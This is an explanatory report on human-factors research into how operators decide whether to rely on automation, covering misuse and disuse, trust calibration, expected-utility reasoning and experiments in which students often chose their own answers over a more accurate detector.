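# How operators decide whether to use automation: rational choice and other influences

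## What does an operator decide, and what counts as a mistake?

An airline pilot at cruising altitude can fly the aircraft by hand or engage the autopilot. A tired pilot lets the heading wander, but an autopilot will hold its set course even when that course is wrong. The pilot has to decide which to use for the next stretch and is responsible for the flight either way. Plant engineers, baggage screeners, radiologists and people who work with AI systems face the same kind of choice. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have studied for several decades how operators make these choices and how often they choose badly.

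In this literature, an operator is the person responsible for a task that a machine could wholly or partly do. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines automation as technology that actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. That covers an autopilot, a smoke alarm, a program that circles a suspicious shape on an X-ray and a language model that suggests a diagnosis. The review opens with cases in which operators relied on automation too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost part of the benefit.

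### Switching on, following, checking

"Relying on automation" can refer to any of three decisions, and one accident involved all three. In December 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 was descending through a valley towards Cali, Colombia. According to *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), the crew typed part of the code for a radio beacon near Cali into the flight computer, which returned a list of matches. The crew took the top entry out of long habit, but it was a beacon at Bogotá, behind the aircraft. The computer began the turn, and the aircraft hit a mountain.

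The crew had let the computer steer, as airline crews routinely do. In this case they had also accepted its first suggestion, and they had not caught the turn in time. Letting the computer steer was probably sensible, but accepting its first suggestion was not. An investigator who asked only whether the crew relied on automation would miss this difference.

How separate these decisions are depends on the machine. In the dissertation *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, Patton (2023) distinguishes automation that is always present from discretionary automation, whose presence a person controls. An autopilot is discretionary because the operator can switch it on or off, and researchers can measure dependence on it by the share of time it is on. A collision warning that sounds whenever its sensors detect an obstacle is always present, so the operator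 can choose only whether to act on it. For alarms, Patton also adopts the distinction between compliance (agreeing when the alarm signals a problem) and reliance (agreeing when it stays silent). Many authors use "reliance" more loosely, for any dependence on automation.

Aids that are always present are harder to study, because an operator can agree with an aid without having followed it. Suppose a screener and a detector each correctly classify 80 per cent of bags as safe or unsafe, and their errors are independent. They will agree on 68 per cent of bags (64 per cent where both are right and 4 per cent where both are wrong) even if the screener never looks at the detector's output.

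An operator who decides to use automation must also decide whether to check its work. In Drzakowski's (2005) *The Effects of Person and Machine Characteristics on Operator Use and Monitoring*, 253 undergraduates searched X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives. They could use an "automated weapons detector", and those who did then chose whether to check its decisions for errors. An operator can be right to use automation and still make the wrong decision about checking it. The Royal Majesty's officers, for example, had good reason to use a navigation system, but they failed to compare the position it gave with any other source.

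### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

The field's standard vocabulary comes from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who distinguished the use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Use means that the operator voluntarily turns the automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance on it, which can lead to poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse. Abuse occurs when designers automate a function, and managers install the result, without due regard for the effect on human performance. Operators are then left with whatever work the machine doesn't do, and Parasuraman and Riley argue that this can promote misuse and disuse. Designers and managers may therefore share the blame for an operator's bad choice.

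Calling automation overused or underused requires a standard for how much use is right, as their account of alarms shows. They write that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and that they often arise because nobody considered how rare the dangerous condition is when setting the alarm's threshold. Suppose a detector catches every real fault and goes off wrongly in 1 per cent of normal cases. If one case in 1,000 contains a fault, about ten in every eleven alarms will be false. An operator who stops responding is neglecting the automation, but whether that is a mistake depends on how the burden of responding compares with the harm a missed fault would cause.

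### Judging by the outcome or by what one could expect

Researchers have used two standards for overreliance, sometimes within the same work. Dzindolet and colleagues start with a rational decision maker, who relies on an aid when doing so maximises gains or minimises losses. Failing to rely on it in those cases is disuse, and relying on it when one's own judgement would serve better is misuse. In one of their experiments, students saw about 200 slides of terrain for three-quarters of a second each and had to decide whether a camouflaged soldier was in the picture. Before they decided, an aid indicated whether a soldier was present, and it was right 60, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the group. The researchers instead measured misuse as the student's probability of error when the aid was wrong, and disuse as the probability of error when the aid was right. Misuse was 0.27 and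 disuse was 0.13, and they concluded that misuse was more common.

That inference is weak. Suppose the aid is right on 90 slides in 100, an unaided observer is right on 70, and the observer cannot tell which slides the aid gets wrong. The best policy is to follow the aid every time. An observer who does so will err on every slide where the aid errs and on no others, so the measure will show total misuse and no disuse, even though the observer could not have done better.

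*In Search of Verifiability* (2023), a paper on AI systems that explain their advice, calls the two standards outcome-graded and strategy-graded reliance. Outcome-graded reliance is appropriate if the person accepts correct advice and rejects incorrect advice. Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate if the person defers to the AI when it can be expected to outperform them and not otherwise. The paper argues against grading by outcome because nobody can apply that standard until the result is known, and because it can give opposite verdicts on identical decisions. Suppose two loan applications have the same details and the AI makes the same prediction for both, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. By the outcome standard, accepting the prediction was appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, though no one could have told the cases apart. Or suppose a person is right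 60 per cent of the time and an AI is right 99.999 per cent of the time. If the person is unsure and defers to the AI on the rare occasion when it is wrong, the outcome standard counts that reliance as inappropriate.

The paper acknowledges that a strategy standard has its own difficulty, because one must specify what information the expectation is based on. Past accuracy alone can only support always using the machine or always using the human, while details of the case let the operator choose between them case by case. A camera's automatic exposure, for example, is usually accurate but can go wrong in snow, so an experienced photographer overrides it there and leaves it on elsewhere. For a beginner who doesn't know about the problem with snow, always leaving it on may be the best available policy.

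Researchers still grade decisions by outcome partly because it is easy. They need only the right answers and the participants' responses, with no theory of what anyone could have known. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) scores appropriate reliance this way, as following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. The rate at which they overrode incorrect advice was 40.0 per cent without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference well within chance. The overall score rose, but the paper rightly warns against reading this as evidence that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. When an aid is right more often than wrong, people can raise such a score simply by agreeing with it more. Outcome data are still useful if one compares them with the results that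 the best available policy would have produced.

In this report, misuse means depending on automation when the operator could expect to do better without it, and disuse means not depending on it when the operator could expect to do better with it. That expectation is based on the past performance of the operator and the automation, and on whatever the operator could see of the case before acting. The outcome of a single case therefore doesn't show whether the decision was a mistake.

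### Why an attitude is not a behaviour

Explanations of misuse and disuse often begin with trust. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Self-confidence is the operator's belief in their own ability to do the task by hand. Researchers usually measure both by asking operators. In experiments that Lee and Moray published in 1992 and 1994, people ran a simulated orange-juice pasteurisation plant with three subsystems, each of which they could control manually or automatically. At the end of each session, they filled in a questionnaire about their trust in the automation and their confidence in manual control. Dependence means acting on the machine's output or leaving the task to it, as these participants did when they chose automatic control. An observer can record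 it without asking the operator.

Lee and See distinguish attitude from behaviour using a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. An operator may trust the automation and intend to use it, yet have no time to engage it, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Conversely, Patton suggests that a very difficult task can nearly force operators to depend on an aid, whatever they think of it. Operators are also choosing between the machine and themselves, so someone who trusts the autopilot may still leave it off if they trust their own flying more.

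People's stated trust in automation correlates only weakly with their dependence on it. Patton collected published correlations between the two and found a weighted average of 0.15, which means that differences in trust accounted for about 2 per cent of the differences in behaviour. This average is rough, because the individual correlations ran from −0.23 to 0.71, some came from groups of six or 18 people, and they mixed switching a machine on with agreeing with its advice. People who trusted the automation more also looked at it less. The average correlation in eye-movement studies was −0.31, but there were only two such studies, of 35 and six people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a closer connection in an experiment with AI advice. People's stated reliance on the system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendations,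 which still leaves more than four-fifths of the variation in behaviour unexplained.

Some researchers measure trust by how much operators depend on the automation, a practice that Patton criticises. It makes the claim that trust drives use true by definition, and it hides the operators who are most interesting here, those whose use of a machine doesn't match what they think of it.

### Three ways to choose wrongly

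Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, trace bad choices to three kinds of error. In a recognition error, the operator does not realise that both an automated and a manual option are available. In an appraisal error, the operator misjudges how well one or both would work. In an action error, the operator knowingly chooses the option with the worse expected outcome. By 2007 Beck and his co-workers were calling the last an intent error, which is a clearer name because the fault lies in the operator's intention, even if the action is carried out perfectly.

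A baggage screener might search an image by eye although the detector beside her would do better. She may not know that she can switch it on (a recognition error), or she may believe that she finds more knives than it does (an appraisal error). She may also have seen both scores and accepted that the detector's is higher, but still choose to search by eye (an intent error). Her behaviour would look the same in all three cases, but her employer would need a different remedy for each. Telling her about the switch would correct the recognition error, and showing her the scores might correct the appraisal error. If she had made an intent error, she would learn nothing from seeing the scores again, because she already accepts them.

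Only the intent error is plainly irrational. Rationality here means choosing well given one's own aims and beliefs, and a screener who makes an intent error takes the option she herself considers worse. A screener who does not know that the switch exists picks the best option she knows of. One who underrates the detector may also be choosing sensibly on a false estimate, and the estimate itself may be reasonable. If she has watched the machine handle ten bags and it happened to miss two knives, her evidence supports a low opinion of it. Appraisal errors can be irrational, as when someone is shown a clear record and refuses to learn from it, but the fault then lies in how they formed the belief and has to be demonstrated separately.

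A choice is a mistake only if it is worse when everything the operator cares about is counted. A pilot may hand-fly an approach that the autopilot would fly more precisely, in order to keep in practice. If the practice is worth the small loss of precision, the pilot has made no error. A person may also want to beat the machine. Beck, McKinney and colleagues (2009) studied that motive in *Effects of Human—Machine Competition on Intent Errors in a Target Detection Task*, expecting it to strengthen as operators became more personally invested in working unaided. We cannot tell from the behaviour alone whether such rivalry is a cause of error or one more thing the operator values. That requires an account of what was at stake in the choice and how much each part should weigh, which the rule of expected utility tries to supply.

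## What would a rational operator do?

An operator who follows the rule of expected utility starts by listing what could happen under manual control and under automatic control. For each option, the operator multiplies the probability of every outcome by its utility, a number for how good or bad that outcome would be, and adds up the products. The rational choice is the option with the larger sum. In symbols, where Σ means "add up over all outcomes":

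EU(manual) = Σ P(outcome if manual) × U(outcome)

EU(automatic) = Σ P(outcome if automatic) × U(outcome)

Suppose a correct answer is worth 10 points and a wrong one nothing. An operator who is right 85 per cent of the time can expect 8.5 points per case working by hand, and 9 points using a machine that is right 90 per cent of the time. In this example, a rational operator would use whichever is more accurate. This rule works only because every error is equally bad and there is no penalty for using the machine.

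The utility of automation depends on more than its accuracy. In *Designing Human-Centered Automation*, a paper on collision-avoidance systems for cars, Goodrich and Boer (2000) argue that a decision to automate must take account of the operator's autonomy, capabilities and preferences as well as the technology's capabilities. For example, a driver who enjoys driving loses some of that enjoyment when the car takes over, which lowers the utility of automation for that driver.

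Utility also differs from money. Suppose a firm always loses $100 a day by doing a job manually. With a machine, it would lose nothing on 99 days out of 100 and $9,000 on the other, an average of only $90 a day. But if a single loss of $9,000 would bankrupt the firm, it can rationally stay with manual work, because bankruptcy is far more than 90 times as bad as losing $100.

### When one kind of error is worse

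In a hypothetical screening task, 100 bags pass through a scanner, and ten of them contain a weapon. Searching by eye, the operator misses two weapons and raises 12 false alarms, while the machine misses five weapons and raises two false alarms. The machine is more accurate, with seven errors to the operator's 14.

Now suppose that a missed weapon counts as 20 points of harm and a false alarm, which leads to a short hand search, counts as 1. The operator's errors add up to 52 points (2 × 20 + 12 × 1) and the machine's to 102 (5 × 20 + 2 × 1). The machine makes half as many errors but does about twice as much harm, so an operator who gives it the job because it is more accurate is misusing it.

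Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, turned this kind of comparison into a general method for deciding whether a human or a machine should detect failures. The method requires the probabilities of a miss and a false alarm for both human and machine. It also requires the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions, and the prior probability of a failure, meaning how likely a failure is before anyone has looked. If right decisions cost nothing, the expected cost per case is:

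prior × P(miss) × cost of a miss + (1 − prior) × P(false alarm) × cost of a false alarm

A rational operator would compare the expected harm from their own errors with that from the machine's, and choose whichever is lower. In the baggage example, the operator misses 20 per cent of weapons and stops 13.3 per cent of harmless bags, while the machine misses 50 per cent and stops 2.2 per cent. If ten in every 100 bags contain weapons, the operator is the better choice whenever a miss is more than three and a third times as harmful as a false alarm.

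The prior can change the answer even if the costs stay the same. The table below adds a second case with the same error rates and costs, but where only ten bags in 1,000 contain a weapon.

| | Misses | False alarms | Total errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, 10 weapons in 100 bags | 2 | 12 | 14 | 52 |
| Machine, 10 weapons in 100 bags | 5 | 2 | 7 | 102 |
| Operator, 10 weapons in 1,000 bags | 2 | 132 | 134 | 172 |
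| Machine, 10 weapons in 1,000 bags | 5 | 22 | 27 | 122 |

The operator and the machine are as good as before at telling weapons from harmless objects, but the machine is now cheaper. Searching by eye is now the better choice only if more than one bag in 55 contains a weapon. A screener could therefore be right to search by eye in a training exercise with many planted weapons but wrong to do so at an airport, where weapons are rare. This also matters for laboratory studies, which often use far more targets than an operator would meet at work. In the camouflaged-soldier experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues, about half the slides contained a soldier.

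Sheridan and Parasuraman offer their method for designing and evaluating systems. A designer usually has to decide once whether to automate, using average figures, but an operator has to decide on a particular night, when tiredness may have reduced their skill. In the first example, if tiredness raises the screener's misses from two to five, the cost of searching by eye rises from 52 to 112, and the machine becomes the better choice until the screener has rested.

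Dzindolet and colleagues use the term "perceived utility" more narrowly. In their framework, an aid's perceived utility is high if the operator thinks it is more reliable than manual work. An operator who judged the baggage machine this way would choose wrongly. The framework includes rewards, penalties and the effort required, but it treats them as influences on how hard the operator works instead of considering them together with reliability. The narrower definition caused no problem in the soldier experiment described earlier, because the researchers had told participants that both kinds of error were equally serious.

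### The price of switching

In the earlier example, the operator is right 85 per cent of the time, the machine is right 90 per cent of the time, and each correct answer earns 10 points. Suppose that setting up the machine takes effort worth 3 points. Using the machine gains the operator half a point per case on average, so it takes six cases to make up those 3 points. An operator with four cases left can expect 34 points by hand and 33 with the machine, and should carry on by hand even though the machine is more accurate. If the operator had to set up the machine again for every case, it would never be worth using.

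The effort of switching modes can also be a reason to leave automation on. Dzindolet and colleagues call this effort "cognitive overhead" and, following Parasuraman and Riley, argue that a high overhead can lead to misuse if the operator started with the machine on and to disuse if it was off. But some of this inertia is rational. Suppose that switching in either direction takes effort worth 3 points, and that the better option changes every few cases. Two equally skilled operators with identical machines might sensibly spend the whole day in different modes because they started in different modes. An investigator who looked only at accuracy would conclude that neither was paying attention to performance. Evidence is needed to determine whether operators actually weigh effort in this way.

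The effort of setting up a machine matters less when the stakes are higher. If a correct answer is worth 100 points instead of 10, using the machine gains 5 points per case, enough to make up for the set-up effort on the first one. Raising the stakes therefore strengthens the case for whichever option performs better. Dzindolet and colleagues predict instead that grave penalties for failure will make operators work harder and depend less on automation, and they suggest that disuse may therefore be the bigger problem in combat. Soldiers would be right to respond this way if they outperform their machines. If the machines are better, soldiers would be leaving them off when doing so does the most harm.

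### When either choice is rational

If human and machine offer the same expected utility, neither is a wrong choice for the operator, but researchers can easily mistake such a choice for an error. In one experiment that Dzindolet and colleagues review, students judged 200 slides and then chose whether their own answers or the aid's would determine their reward. Some learned that the aid had made about as many errors as they had. Of these students, 71 per cent justified relying on themselves by writing that they would earn no more by relying on the aid.

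The researchers ask why these students chose themselves if the choice made no difference to the reward. They propose that self-reliance gives people an illusion of control, and they cite research showing that people often behave illogically to get one. That may explain the preference, but the choice wasn't illogical. The students were correct about the reward and had to pick one option, so even a slight liking for their own answers was reason enough. A strong tendency to choose oneself in such a case shows what people prefer when nothing else is at stake, but it doesn't show that they would give up a better machine to rely on themselves.

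The tie is also the point at which a rational operator's behaviour should change. Suppose that only accuracy matters and that the operator is right 85 per cent of the time. Improving the machine from 60 to 80 per cent should not affect whether the operator uses it, but improving it from 84 to 86 per cent should make the operator switch from never using it to always using it. Dzindolet and colleagues similarly predict that operators will use a more reliable aid more often only if they come to see it as more reliable than themselves.

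A rational operator's trust could therefore rise a long way without any change in behaviour. Fully rational operators could show only a weak correlation between trust and dependence if most of them were well above or well below the point of equality. So the weak average correlation that Patton found is not, by itself, a sign of irrationality.

### Trust as a probability

The examples so far give each machine a single accuracy figure, but real machines do better in some conditions than in others. Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman (1998) included this variation in a model called Argument-based Probabilistic Trust. As Dzindolet and colleagues describe it, the model defines trust as the perceived probability that a system will be reliable in a given situation. This estimate can go straight into the expected-utility sum, unlike the attitude that Lee and See call trust. An operator can also trust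 the same machine to different degrees in different conditions, such as clear weather and fog.

Suppose a machine is right 95 per cent of the time in clear weather and 70 per cent of the time in fog, and one case in five occurs in fog. The machine is then right 90 per cent of the time overall, while the operator is right 85 per cent of the time in any weather. An operator who knows only these overall figures should always use the machine. An operator who also knows how fog affects the machine should take over in fog, which raises overall accuracy from 90 to 93 per cent.

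Lee and See define calibration as how well a person's trust matches what the machine can do. Resolution, a term they take from Cohen and colleagues, is how finely that trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Trust has temporal specificity if it follows the machine's changes from moment to moment. An operator who rates the machine as 90 per cent reliable in all weather is right on average, but too pessimistic in sunshine and too optimistic in fog.

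An experiment with 30 instructor pilots suggests that such knowledge has practical value. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, each pilot flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator with a decision aid for icing. Half the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half also received continual updates on its confidence. Those who received updates had significantly fewer icing-related stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy better. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when that response wasn't working. The pilots without updates may have made the best use of what they knew, so their extra stalls don't show that they were irrational. *A design methodology for trust cue calibration in cognitive agents* (de Visser, Cohen, Parasuraman and colleagues, 2014) later treated the same idea as a design problem,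 describing how to create visual cues that bring operators' trust in a system into line with its actual trustworthiness.

Dzindolet and colleagues point out that even operators who know exactly how accurate a machine is must compare its accuracy with their own. If fog reduces the machine's accuracy to 70 per cent and the operator's to 60 per cent, the operator should trust the machine less in fog but still use it.

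### The value of trying it out

An operator often has to use a machine to find out how good it is. Lee and See point out that people tend not to use a system they distrust, so they learn little about it and their trust has little chance to grow. The problem is worst with automation that carries out actions. An operator who ignores a system that highlights possible targets can still see how good its suggestions are, but an operator who runs a pump by hand learns nothing about the automatic pump controller. Lee and See suggest that this may be one reason why operators' trust doesn't fully recover when unreliable automation improves.

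A rational operator would therefore sometimes use a machine that they expect to be slightly less accurate than they are. Suppose an operator is right 85 per cent of the time and has 100 cases to judge, with 10 points for each correct answer. As far as the operator knows, a new machine is equally likely to be good (right 95 per cent of the time) or poor (right 70 per cent of the time), so its expected accuracy is 82.5 per cent. An operator who considered only the next case would leave the machine off, and could make the same choice for all 100.

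An operator who tries the machine on the first ten cases loses 2.5 points on average. Suppose the operator then keeps the machine if it has made no more than one error and otherwise returns to manual work. A good machine will pass this test about 91 per cent of the time and a poor one about 15 per cent. Allowing for the chance of keeping a poor machine or rejecting a good one, the operator can expect to finish about 28.5 points ahead of someone who never tried the machine. If there were only ten cases in total, the operator would lose 2.5 points on average by trying it.

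Lee and See mention this kind of exploratory behaviour, in which people knowingly accept worse performance for a while to learn how a system behaves. An investigator who scored only the ten trial cases would call this exploration misuse. The same reasoning applies to an operator who always leaves the machine on and so has little idea how well they would do by hand. An occasional manual session may teach them enough to justify a small loss in performance, even apart from the practice it gives. A simulator is a better place to learn either lesson when an error could kill someone.

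### Bad luck, limited time and limited attention

The right choice often turns out badly, so a bad result does not by itself show that the operator chose wrongly. Suppose again that the machine is right 90 per cent of the time and the operator 85 per cent, and that each handles a separate set of ten similar cases. The operator will get more right than the machine about 24 per cent of the time, and they will tie about 26 per cent of the time, so the machine will do better only about half the time. Even after 200 cases each, the operator has about a 6 per cent chance of having got more right.

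Lee and See cite an argument by Moray (2003) that operators may monitor automation optimally, by balancing the effort of monitoring against the probability of failure. Suppose that a machine fails once in 200 cases, an unnoticed failure loses the operator 100 points, and a check that always finds the failure loses 1 point. Without checks, the expected loss is half a point per case, so checking every case loses more than it saves. An operator who lets a failure through under these conditions has been unlucky rather than complacent. If an unnoticed failure lost 500 points, the same operator should check every time. It would be hard to defend the crew of the Royal Majesty on these grounds, since comparing the ship's position with a second source takes little effort and running aground is very expensive.

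All these calculations assume that the operator has the time and ability to do them. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon used the term bounded rationality for decision-making by people with limited time, knowledge and ability to calculate. Lee and See accept that expected-value calculations help evaluate how much trust would be appropriate, but they doubt that trust develops this way. They cite research showing that expert decision-makers seldom calculate consciously or compare every alternative.

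An operator with limited attention can still choose well by adopting a good rule of thumb. In the fog example, switching with the weather raises accuracy by 3 percentage points, which is worth 0.3 points per case if each correct answer earns 10 points. If judging the visibility takes attention worth 0.5 points per case, the best policy is to leave the machine on in all weather. An observer who ignored this use of attention would record misuse in every foggy case. A driver with two seconds to respond to a collision warning can't work out the probability that it is false. The driver can only follow a rule adopted beforehand, such as braking whenever the warning sounds, so we should judge whether that rule was a good one.

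This defence needs limits, because one could excuse almost any choice by saying that the operator was too busy to make a better one. An experimenter can test it by giving people plenty of time and telling them the scores. If they had been choosing badly because they lacked time or couldn't keep track of the scores, they should now choose better. If they still choose the worse option, something else must explain it.

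### What an experiment must control

To show that a choice was irrational, an experimenter must first show that the other option was better by enough to rule out chance. This requires testing the human and the machine on the same cases, or on equally difficult ones. If operators can see the machine's answer before giving their own, the experimenter must also consider how well they could do by combining the two. Participants also need to know the scores, because someone who picks the worse option after a few minutes' experience may have made a reasonable appraisal error. It helps to ask participants which option they think would do better, since people don't always believe the figures they are given.

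The experimenter should also tell participants the penalty for each kind of error and how common the targets are, and make sure the two options take the same effort. Participants should make the choice at the end or for a known number of cases, so that they have no reason to pick an option just to learn about it.

Dzindolet and colleagues describe a design that meets many of these conditions. The students chose between their own answers and the aid's after they had judged all 200 slides, so neither option saved them work. Some had just seen how many errors they and the aid had made. They would receive a 50-cent cafeteria coupon for every correct decision in ten randomly chosen trials, so a miss cost as much as a false alarm.

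The design did not establish how much the students cared about anything besides coupons. A student who was right 80 per cent of the time could expect $4.00 from their own answers and $4.50 from an aid that was right 90 per cent of the time. Anyone who would give up 50 cents to earn the reward by their own work was therefore right to decline the aid. Some students may have had this preference, since some gave moral reasons for relying on themselves. In one of the experiments, about 17 per cent of those with an automated aid gave such reasons, as did about 44 per cent of those who believed that their aid was another participant. One student wrote that a reward based on their own performance seemed "more 'fair'".

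An experimenter could test this explanation by raising the reward until few people would give up so much for fairness, or by asking students what they wanted to achieve. If a student knew the scores, wanted only to win as many coupons as possible and still turned down the better aid, that would be an intent error.

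## Given a straight choice, do operators pick the better performer?

Operators usually do not pick the better performer, at least among the American college students whom researchers have tested most often. In the soldier-detection experiments, most students chose to earn their reward from their own answers, even just after learning that a machine had made far fewer errors than they had. In one experiment, feedback and training in how to choose reduced the proportion who relied on their own answers to 29 per cent, so the preference is strong but can be changed.

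### Two hundred slides and one choice

The students saw each of the 200 or so terrain slides, which were photographs of Fort Sill, a US Army post in Oklahoma, for about three-quarters of a second. Some slides showed a soldier, who was sometimes in plain view and sometimes hard to find. After each slide, students said whether there had been a soldier and rated their confidence. They then saw the result from a "contrast detector", which the researchers described as a computer routine that scanned the photograph for contrasts suggesting a human being.

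Dzindolet and colleagues suspected that, in the version where the detector gave its verdict first, students relied on it instead of searching the slides themselves. Making students answer first removed that influence. It also gave the student and the detector separate scores on the same slides, so it was clear which had done better.

After the last slide, some students were told how many errors they and the detector had made. Each student then chose whether their own decisions or the detector's would earn the 50-cent coupons in ten randomly chosen trials, and explained the choice in writing.

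In a 1999 experiment by Moes, Knox, Pierce and Beck, students learned that the detector had made half as many errors as they had over 200 trials. According to Dzindolet and colleagues, 67 per cent of them still chose their own decisions over the detector's. In experiments that Dzindolet's group published the same year, 81 per cent of the students who learned that the detector was far superior did the same. If the students had chosen at random, only about half would have turned down the better option.

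The students had no reason to worry that the detector had just been lucky and would do worse next time, because the coupons depended on slides that both had already judged. Suppose a student had made 40 errors on the 200 slides and the detector had made 20. Ten of those slides drawn at random would include, on average, two of the student's errors and one of the detector's, so the student could expect more coupons by choosing the detector, even if its score was entirely due to luck.

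Students lost one coupon for each error, whether a miss or a false alarm, so they could tell from the error counts alone which option had the higher expected reward.

### Misjudging the machine or refusing it

Students who did not receive the error counts could easily misjudge the detector, because they saw only whether it agreed with them. Suppose again that the student makes 40 errors and the detector 20, and that their errors are independent. They will disagree on about 52 slides, with the detector right on 36 and the student right on 16. A student who blamed the detector for every disagreement would think it had made 52 errors instead of 20.

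The students initially expected the machine to perform well. In one of the 1999 experiments, the researchers told some students that they would work with the contrast detector and others that they would see the decisions of a previous participant. They told both groups that the aid was not perfect, and asked how many errors it would make in the next 200 trials. Dzindolet and colleagues report that students guessed, on average, about 14 errors for the detector and 46 for the person. Students who expected the detector to be right 93 per cent of the time had good reason to choose it, unless they expected to do better themselves. Working through the slides may have lowered their estimate of the detector, or they may have chosen to rely on themselves for some other reason.

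Overconfidence in one's own judgement could also cause an appraisal error. Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, studied this with a different task, in which participants used five cues to decide whether a prospective juror favoured physician-assisted suicide. Participants could also see the judgements of an equation that classified 77 per cent of cases correctly. Sieck and Arkes concluded that overconfidence is hard to reduce and contributes to the neglect of such aids. People who have never seen their own score can easily believe they would beat 77 per cent, which is much harder to believe after seeing both scores.

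Feedback helps to separate the appraisal errors and intent errors that Beck and colleagues distinguish. Seeing and believing the scores should correct an appraisal error but not an intent error. In an experiment from 2000, Dzindolet, Beck and Pierce found that students disused the detector less if they received feedback on its superior performance after each trial, at the end of the 200 trials, or both, so some of the disuse had come from appraisal errors.

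In *Automation Usage Decisions* (2007), Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce also tried to reduce both kinds of error. They used feedback to reduce appraisal errors and scenario training to reduce intent errors. The training presented operators with example situations to discourage them from disregarding performance when they chose. The table shows their results alongside the two from 1999.

| Experiment | What operators received | Chose themselves over a better machine |
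|---|---|---|
| Moes and others, 1999 | Feedback | 67% |
| Dzindolet and others, 1999 | Feedback | 81% |
| Beck and others, 2007 | Neither feedback nor training | 84% |
| Beck and others, 2007 | Feedback | 55% |
| Beck and others, 2007 | Feedback and scenario training | 29% |

In the 2007 experiment, feedback lowered disuse by 29 percentage points. If the groups were otherwise alike, about 29 in 100 operators turned down the machine only because they had misjudged the scores. More may have misjudged them, since some operators probably underrated the machine but would have refused it even if they had known the scores.

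The remaining 55 per cent are harder to explain. Some may not have believed the figures, and others may have preferred to earn the reward by their own work. Neither group made an intent error, so at most 55 per cent of the operators who had feedback made such errors, and the true share was probably lower.

The training gives some idea of how much lower. It reduced disuse by another 26 points without improving the machine or raising the reward, so these operators apparently already had the information they needed and had not acted on it. It seems fair to count most of these 26 points as intent errors. The training could have changed what operators wanted instead of correcting a mistake, but if a short exercise was enough to make them give up their preference for their own answers, they probably did not hold it firmly.

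Alternatively, the training may simply have shown participants which answer the researchers wanted. If they had learned only to favour machines, operators with an inferior machine should have chosen it too. Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce found little misuse, which counts against this version of the objection. However, participants could also have understood that the researchers wanted them to pick themselves or the machine, whichever had the higher score. To rule that out, an experimenter would have to let them choose in private, or test whether they still chose well on a different task some weeks later.

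The low rate of misuse is weak evidence that operators judged well, because someone who always relies on themselves will never misuse a machine. To tell whether operators follow performance, an investigator must compare how often they choose the machine when it is better and when it is worse. Without feedback or training, only 16 per cent chose the machine when it was better. Even if nobody had chosen it when it was worse, its performance would have affected the choices of fewer than one operator in six.

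In the three experiments, between 55 and 81 per cent of students refused a better machine after feedback. The experiments may have differed in how much better the machine was or in how the students learned the scores, so it is safer to conclude that more than half refused than to rely on any one figure. Beck and Pierce worked on all three experiments, so the results are not independent replications.

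### A small reward and a single decision

The students stood to lose very little money by relying on their own answers. Even a student who guessed on every slide could expect to earn $2.50 in coupons, compared with $5.00 from a perfect detector. If the detector made half as many errors as the student, a student who did no worse than guessing would lose at most $1.25 on average by refusing it. A preference for earning the reward through their own work could therefore explain some of the refusals.

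Dzindolet and colleagues acknowledge that none of their experiments varied the reward, but they predict that larger rewards or penalties would have reduced disuse. This seems to conflict with their other prediction, that high stakes make people work harder and depend less on automation. The two are compatible if the timing of the choice matters. A soldier who decides before a search can respond to high stakes by searching harder, but a student who has already judged all the slides can only accept or reject the higher score.

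Cornelius (2015), in *The Impact of S1 Versus S2 Thinking on Automation Usage Decisions*, a thesis that Beck supervised, did vary the reward. Participants made simulated firing decisions like those soldiers face in combat, and some could rely on advice from a machine that never made an error. Depending on the group, they could earn 0, 3 or 6 credit points by deciding correctly. The number of points had no statistically significant effect in any analysis. Participants with the machine made fewer errors than those without it.

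This result weakens the idea that people reject good advice only because nothing depends on it, but does not rule it out. A non-significant difference can still be real, and six points may have mattered little to the participants. Participants responded faster with the machine than without it when they chose correctly, but more slowly when they chose wrongly. Carelessness would probably have produced quick errors, so they seem more likely to have hesitated over the advice and then gone against it, although difficult cases could also have caused both the delay and the error.

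Each student in the soldier experiments made only one choice about the coupons, so the experiments cannot show whether a refusal rate of 55 per cent means that slightly more than half of the students would refuse the machine every time or that all of them would refuse it slightly more than half the time. The first case would call for a remedy aimed at particular people, while the second might need only a clearer display of the scores. Parasuraman and Riley warn that large individual differences make the use of automation hard to predict, which makes the first case plausible.

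The students also chose only once, so they couldn't learn from the result. Even if they had seen it, luck could easily have hidden the detector's advantage over only ten trials. An operator who made the same choice every day for a month would be much more likely to notice that it hurt their results.

### Choices in other tasks

Evidence from outside the soldier experiments makes it less likely that the result depends on coupons or camouflage. In experiments published in 1996, Victor Riley, who co-wrote the standard account of misuse and disuse, found that students favoured manual over automatic control even when this was clearly not the best strategy. Yet in 1994 he had found that people were more likely to rely too much on a reliable automated system than on a less reliable one. People can therefore respond to a machine's reliability and still use it too little or too much. Dzindolet and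 colleagues, who cite both findings, hold that operators' decisions depend on how they think the machine compares with themselves.

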